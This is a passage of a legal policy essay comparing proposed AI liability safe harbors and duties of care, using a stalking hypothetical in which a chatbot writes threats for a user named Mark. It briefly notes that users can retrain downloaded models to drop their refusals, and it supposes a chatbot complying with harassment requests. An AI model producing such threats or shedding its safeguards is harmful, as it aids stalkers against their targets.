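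Such a developer is not a deployer, and a defense for good reporting and response would make little sense for it. It could answer every complaint within an hour and still be unable to stop the misuse. Under an actual-knowledge rule, which makes companies responsible only for misuse they know about, it would face even less risk of liability because it would almost never learn of a particular misuse. The rule could therefore favor companies that had given up any means of finding out.

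The developer's main chance to prevent harm comes before it publishes the model, when it can remove abusive material from the training data, test the model and decide whether to release it. Training the model to refuse helps less, because users can retrain their copies to comply. Jane Doe 4's suit includes a claim about what a developer did before release. Her lawyers have added Stability AI, which published the image model Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. Deepfake Watch reports that they cite a 2023 Stanford study that found child abuse images in the model's training data. She would still have to prove that the company's conduct before release contributed to her injury.

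Holding the developer liable for every later misuse would probably end the publication of capable models. Researchers use these models to study how AI works, and hospitals can run them without sending patient records to another company. The developer often earns nothing from these uses, so it has no income from them to pay for harm caused by misuse. Limiting liability to negligence in preparing the model would discourage publication less.

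Many people who misuse a downloadable model do so by paying for a "nudify" app that runs it for them. The app's operator is a deployer who can keep records and refuse requests. A three-month investigation described by Deepfake Watch traced the businesses behind such services, including model repositories, server firms in Europe and local payment agents. When someone got a service taken down, a copy soon replaced it. A victim's report might therefore do more good if it reached the server firm or the payment agent, which could refuse to deal with the copies too.

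## Proposed safe harbors and duties of care for AI

Several bills and scholarly proposals would specify in advance what an AI company must do about misuse, so that less depends on what a jury later considers reasonable. Some would protect companies that meet certain conditions, and others would create new duties or liability. Most of the American safe harbors would protect companies that get certified or publish safety plans. The proposals closest to the employer defense would change Section 230.

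### Six proposals compared

Policy researcher Dean Ball proposes the broadest safe harbor for misuse in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private organizations to set safety standards for developers of the most capable models and audit those developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined and earned certification would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by their customers.

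Three bills also began as liability shields. California's SB 813 resembled Ball's plan at first, but the version that became law has no shield (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for catastrophes if they published a safety plan. In Congress, the RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors an AI system makes while a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional is using it for a client.

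The remaining two proposals would make online services earn the protection of Section 230. The law professor Danielle Citron and the writer Benjamin Wittes suggested this in *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017). The Deepfake Liability Act, a bill from December 2025, applies a similar idea to stalking and intimate images.

| Proposal | What the company must show | Who has to prove it | What the protection leaves out | What success achieves | Who checks |
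|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private certification plan | A certificate from a licensed private body | Left open | Recklessness, deceit and gross negligence; claims under statutes such as civil rights laws | Bars tort claims over user misuse | The private body every year, with a commission overseeing it |
| California SB 813, as signed | Nothing, since audits are voluntary | The victim still has to prove her claim | There is no shield | Adds one piece of evidence | Auditors designated by the state |
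| Illinois SB 3444 | A published safety plan, which it followed before release, and a published report | Left open | Intentional or reckless conduct; harm smaller than a catastrophe | Bars the claim | Nobody before a lawsuit |
| RISE Act | Published details of the model and its instructions, and warnings for professionals | Left open | Recklessness, willful misconduct and fraud; use outside professional services | Bars the claim | Nobody before a lawsuit |
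| Reasonable-steps condition on Section 230 | Reasonable steps against unlawful uses of its service | The company | Claims that do not concern publishing what users post | Bars claims that treat the company as the publisher of users' content | A court |
| Deepfake Liability Act | A reasonable process to prevent abuse, handle reports and keep evidence | Left open | Probably, content that the company's own model generated | Bars the same claims as the row above | A court, applying federal rules |

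Four of the six proposals leave open who must prove that the company met the conditions. Courts usually put that burden on whoever claims a protection, as the Fourth Circuit did when Cox tried to use the copyright safe harbor. But a careful drafter would still write that rule into the law, because a victim can't see a company's internal records.

Anna's failure to complain would not count against her under any of the six proposals. None has an equivalent to the second part of the employer defense, under which a victim can lose by staying silent.

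### The argument for certification

Ball thinks courts should treat AI like the telephone network and the electricity grid. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company, and nobody expects the power company to pay for crimes committed with a computer. He argues that people use intelligence in everything they do, so almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. A liability rule based on foreseeability would therefore exclude very little, and companies would end up paying for "the negative externalities of civilization itself."

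Ball also doubts that lawsuits would produce good safety standards. Most end in settlement or dismissal and so set no precedent, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone used Manus to do harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part.

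Fathom, an organization where Ball is a fellow, adds that verdicts come too late to help companies choose tests for new models, because a jury may have to decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier. Fathom would have experts define reasonable care in advance and keep the definition current. It also accepts that AI will be too widespread to be "broadly exempt from liability" and that plaintiffs need access to the courts.

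Certification has an advantage over a defense based on reporting and response because an auditor can insist on safeguards before a company releases a model. A reporting system acts too late to help the first victim. The safeguards Ball suggests include monitoring for illicit requests and protection against users who try to get around a model's rules.

These are good reasons to tell companies in advance what the law expects, but weaker reasons to excuse a certified company's other careless conduct. A phone company does not compose its customers' threats, but an AI system can. Ball also notes that the industries he compares with AI are among the most heavily regulated in America, while his scheme is voluntary. The foreseeability argument leaves out the other parts of a negligence claim, because a deployer that could foresee stalking is not liable for negligence if no reasonable precaution would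 have prevented it.

Ball's illustrative list of safeguards includes no way for victims to report misuse. Suppose an employee of a certified company reads Anna's report but forgets to pass it on, and Mark keeps his account for two more months. If a court considers this ordinary carelessness rather than gross negligence, the company owes Anna nothing. An employer that forgot a harassment complaint, by contrast, would have trouble proving it took reasonable care to correct the problem promptly.

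Whether companies would join depends on what they expect to pay if they don't. Suppose a developer expects misuse claims to cost it $20 million a year, while certification and the safeguards it requires cost $12 million. It would save $8 million by joining. If courts then ruled that developers owe no duty to people like Anna, the expected cost of claims might fall to $2 million, and the developer would do better to leave. So if critics who want less liability for AI succeeded in court, Ball's plan would become less attractive to developers.

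Ball would accept weaker protection as a compromise. The law could replace the bar with a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, either for all claims or only for those above a threshold such as $500 million in property damage. Alternatively, it could remove protection above the threshold. He expects fewer companies to join if the law offers only a presumption.

### Who would check the certifiers

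Under Ball's plan, the private bodies would compete for developers' business, and a developer might prefer a lenient one. To discourage this, he would let the commission revoke the license of a body that neglected its work. Every company that body had certified would then lose its protection, even if the company had done nothing wrong, which would give companies a reason to avoid certifiers with bad reputations. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. A commission might hesitate to use it against a certifier with many large clients, since one decision could expose them all to lawsuits.

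He also acknowledges that many of the people qualified to do this work would come from AI companies and might own shares in them. He suggests making them sell the shares, limiting the proportion of staff from the industry and keeping recent industry employees off the certifiers' boards. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* raised a similar concern, urging lawmakers to be careful about who certifies that a company is making a good-faith effort.

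AI Frontiers also noted that there may be too few qualified auditors and that companies may produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes research on the second problem in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Operators there followed formal procedures while overlooking dangers that were uncomfortable to acknowledge, so a certificate based on those procedures would have been little evidence that the plants were safe.

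A fixed standard can also protect an industry that is careless as a whole. In 1932, a court found a tugboat owner negligent because his tug had no working radio receiver, even though most tugs did not carry one. The receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. If certification had been a complete defense and the standard had followed common practice, the owner would have won.

Annual audits may also be too infrequent for AI. Ball writes that companies update their models almost every week, which is one reason he would certify the company rather than each model. Certifying the company helps if an auditor can judge how it makes changes without examining each one. Ball also expects certifiers to use AI to monitor their clients between audits, though nobody knows how well this would work.

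### What victims would lose

Ball criticizes lawsuits for compensating people inefficiently. He estimates that victims receive about half of what defendants pay in tort cases, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. In the federal program for people injured by vaccines, which replaces most lawsuits, about 85 percent reaches victims. But the vaccine program pays people when they give up the right to sue. Ball's outline includes no such fund, so Anna would lose her claim against a certified company and get nothing in return.

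An alternative is to cap liability, as the United States does for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits a nuclear operator's liability for radiation damage to the amount of insurance available to the industry. A cap gives companies some predictability and still leaves victims a source of payment. Kierans and colleagues want governments to link certification to liability caps in AI too. They also note that nuclear operators can be liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when others misuse their systems.

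If a misused model caused $300 million of harm and the developer's liability were capped at $100 million, victims would recover a third of their losses. Under a full safe harbor, they would recover nothing from a certified developer. The cap would not affect a case as small as Anna's, since her losses would fall far below it.

### How California's shield became evidence

SB 813's protection from liability became weaker as the bill was revised. The March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by AI systems that an approved private organization had certified, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, certification only created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

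The version that the governor signed on September 9, 2026, has neither. It treats an audit performed to a recognized standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The Senate approved the final text by 37 votes to none. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, presented it as a way for California to assess AI's safety risks because the federal government would not, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026).

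A state agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations." Companies may pay them at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire one, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

The law would change little in Anna's case. A deployer could already tell a jury about an outside audit, and complying with a standard did not settle whether it had been careful. The new clause refers to any completed audit, favorable or not, so Anna could try to use a critical one against the deployer. Even a favorable audit might reveal little about why nobody answered her report.

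This history is also some evidence of how much protection legislators will accept. A broad shield failed in California, but the idea of outside verification survived. Without the shield, the final law gives developers much less reason to seek an audit than Ball's plan would.

### Protection for publishing a plan

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would give developers a complete defense while requiring much less of them. A developer would have to publish a safety plan, follow it before releasing a model and publish a summary of its test results. A developer that did this would lose the protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The plan must describe how a developer that deploys its own model will monitor it and respond to danger. But the developer has to follow the plan only before release, so it could apparently neglect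 its monitoring afterward and still qualify, as long as the neglect was not reckless.

The bill applies only to "critical harm," which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system that commits what would be a crime without meaningful human involvement. Anna's claim would be far too small. The casualty threshold produces a strange result if a developer carelessly releases a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon. If the attack kills or seriously injures 99 people, the victims and their families can sue for negligence, but if it kills or seriously injures 100, the developer could defeat all of their claims.

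One of the compromises Ball suggests, by contrast, would weaken protection as the harm grew. That is a better incentive, because a company that can't be sued over a catastrophe has less reason to spend money preventing one. The best argument for the Illinois approach is that a single disaster could bankrupt a developer that had behaved fairly well. A liability cap with compulsory insurance would address that worry without leaving the victims unpaid.

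Nobody would have to check the plan before a disaster. A developer could withhold parts of the plan to protect trade secrets or security. A developer could also qualify in other ways, such as by agreeing to follow certain European Union safety rules.

OpenAI supports the bill and Anthropic opposes it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability," Fortune (2026) reported. That exaggerates a little, since developers could still be liable if they were reckless or the harm was smaller. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). The result is less informative than it seems because an opponent commissioned the poll and, as Wisor described it, the question mentioned no conditions.

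The bill has stalled. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) is its return to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026. The legislature instead passed SB 315, which would require large developers to hire independent auditors, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has also supported the SB 315 framework as a basis for a national standard.

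The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, has even less to do with misuse. Under the bill, if a doctor relied on an AI system that recommended a dangerous dose, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025) argues that professionals should be responsible for the advice they give, and that developers should be protected if they disclose enough for professionals to choose their tools well. Mark was not a professional serving a client, so the bill would not affect Anna.

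One part of U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) resembles a knowledge-and-response standard. A developer that discovers a serious new way in which its product can fail has 30 days to update its public documents. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for later harm that the delay causes. However, the developer only has to disclose the problem, not fix it. The bill is also stricter than the Illinois one about secrecy, since a developer must justify each omission in writing and can't withhold safety information as a trade secret. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

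### Earning the protection of Section 230

Citron and Wittes proposed changing Section 230 so that an online service would keep its existing legal protection only if it "takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services." The company would have to show that it had taken such steps, and what counted as reasonable would depend on the type and size of the service.

They thought Twitter would usually pass this test, since it had removed nearly 377,000 pro-terrorism accounts in the first half of 2017 and could not respond to every complaint at once. They were less sympathetic to a dating app that had reportedly ignored more than fifty complaints about a subscriber who was impersonating a man and suggesting that the man was interested in rape. Hundreds of strangers confronted the man at his home and workplace, seeking sex. Like Anna, he could not close the account that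 someone else was using to target him.

This proposal resembles the employer defense more than the other scholarly proposals do. It depends on the company's conduct as a whole, puts the burden of proof on the company, and covers both prevention and response. However, the word "or" could weaken it, because a platform might argue that it only had to do one of the two, while an employer must take care both to prevent harassment and to correct it.

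A platform would also face milder consequences for failing than an employer does. An employer that can't prove its defense is liable for the supervisor's harassment, while a platform that lost Section 230 immunity would only have to defend the lawsuit, and the victim would still need to prove a tort.

Citron and Wittes draw on the history of harassment law. When courts began to recognize claims over hostile workplaces, employers warned that liability would put them out of business or ruin relations between colleagues. Citron and Wittes reply that workplaces survived and became more open to everyone. The comparison shows that an industry can adapt to more liability, but it is weaker evidence about the effects on speech, because a platform carries millions of strangers' posts and loses little by deleting lawful ones to avoid risk.

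FOSTA, a 2018 law, shows how unclear liability rules can lead websites to remove lawful content. Congress removed part of Section 230's protection from websites that assisted sex trafficking. In *How to Fix Section 230* (2023), Citron writes that she had advised Senate staff on the bill and was disappointed by the result. The law penalized "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" trafficking without making clear what that covered. Websites responded by closing whole sections and expelling people who sold sex legally or just discussed it, and sex workers lost places where they had screened clients and shared safety advice. Craigslist shut its personal ads, explaining that "any tool or service can be misused." Citron reported that no state had prosecuted anyone under the new provisions.

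She still favors reform, but concludes that it has to be narrow and clear. The Deepfake Liability Act follows that advice in part. According to U.S. Congress' *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025), a service would keep Section 230 only if it had a reasonable process for dealing with cyberstalking and intimate images made or shared without consent. At a minimum, it would have to:

- prevent such abuse as far as practicable
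- let victims report it, and remove it within 48 hours of a valid request
- keep the data that victims would need in court, and use it for nothing else
- remove or block content that a court has found unlawful.

This bill is the closest to the employer defense because it combines prevention, a complaint channel and a response. It also adds a duty to keep data, which the employer defense lacks. That duty could let Anna prove which account produced her messages, months after Mark had deleted his chats.

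Mark's conduct would fit the bill's definition of cyberstalking, which is a deliberate course of conduct against a particular person that causes substantial distress or fear. But the removal process covers only material published on a service and excludes messaging services, so it would not apply if Mark copied text from a private chat and sent it by phone.

The bill also treats AI output differently from users' posts. It would expand Section 230's definition of a content creator to include someone who creates content through "the use of a generative model." A court would probably take this to mean that a deployer creates what its chatbot writes, and so can't use Section 230 for that output however good its complaint process is. The deployer could argue that Mark was the one who used the model. If that argument failed, chatbot companies couldn't gain immunity for their own output by meeting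 the bill's most demanding conditions, although those conditions could still affect an AI company that hosted users' posts.

The bill has sponsors from both parties. One of them, Representative Celeste Maloy, said companies that take the problem seriously "will keep their protections under the law," according to the Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss (2025). Citron has endorsed the bill. LegisLetter's *H.R. 6334* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to a House committee on the day it was introduced.

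### A bill that would create liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would offer companies no safe harbor. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. A good complaint system would not defeat such a claim, but it could help a developer indirectly. The developer might learn from victims' reports that its design was dangerous, and if it fixed the design, it would have a better defense in later lawsuits.

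If the bill became law, lawmakers would have a stronger reason to consider a defense for careful companies, because product liability can apply even to a company that took reasonable care.

### Britain's reporting duties

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires companies to accept complaints but does not offer them a liability shield in return. Social networks, other services where users share content, and search engines must provide an easy way to report illegal content and act appropriately on complaints. They must also accept reports from non-users who are the subject of the content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

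The rule on outsiders would help people in Anna's position, but the Act was not written for chatbots. Ofcom said in 2024 that the Act covers AI services that let users share chatbots or generated content with one another, and those that search several websites or databases. A chatbot that does neither and talks to one user in private generally falls outside these duties. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

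Even if the Act covers a chatbot, its provider might not have to deal with Anna's complaint. If the chatbot qualifies only because it can search the web, the reporting duty applies to content in search results, which does not include the threats Mark asked it to write. Ofcom also acts on its own priorities, and a fine for a poor complaint system would not compensate her.

### The European position

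The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. Kierans and colleagues note that the Commission dropped the proposal in early 2025. Negligence claims over AI therefore depend mostly on each member state's law.

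The revised Product Liability Directive, the no-fault law mentioned earlier, remains and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. If a company defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume the product was defective. This presumption would help Anna, although the company could try to rebut it.

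The directive also prevents a company from reducing its liability because someone else contributed to the harm, so if the chatbot was defective, Mark's part in the harassment would not excuse the manufacturer. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot is defective because it helps a stalker. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use a product, but the directive's preamble refers to misuse that is "not unreasonable," such as a worker's lapse of attention around machinery. A company could argue that deliberate harassment goes well beyond that. Anna could reply that people are entitled to expect a chatbot to refuse when a user says he wants to frighten someone.

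Her harm would also have to be of a kind the directive covers: death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage or loss of personal data. She could claim for an anxiety disorder diagnosed by a doctor if the messages caused it. She would have to rely on national law if they caused only distress, or if she lost her job because her employer believed the false report.

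Having a good complaint system does not give a company a general defense. A company can sometimes escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect results from the lack of a safety update that was within its control. Reports from victims could therefore count against a deployer that received them and left the chatbot unchanged.
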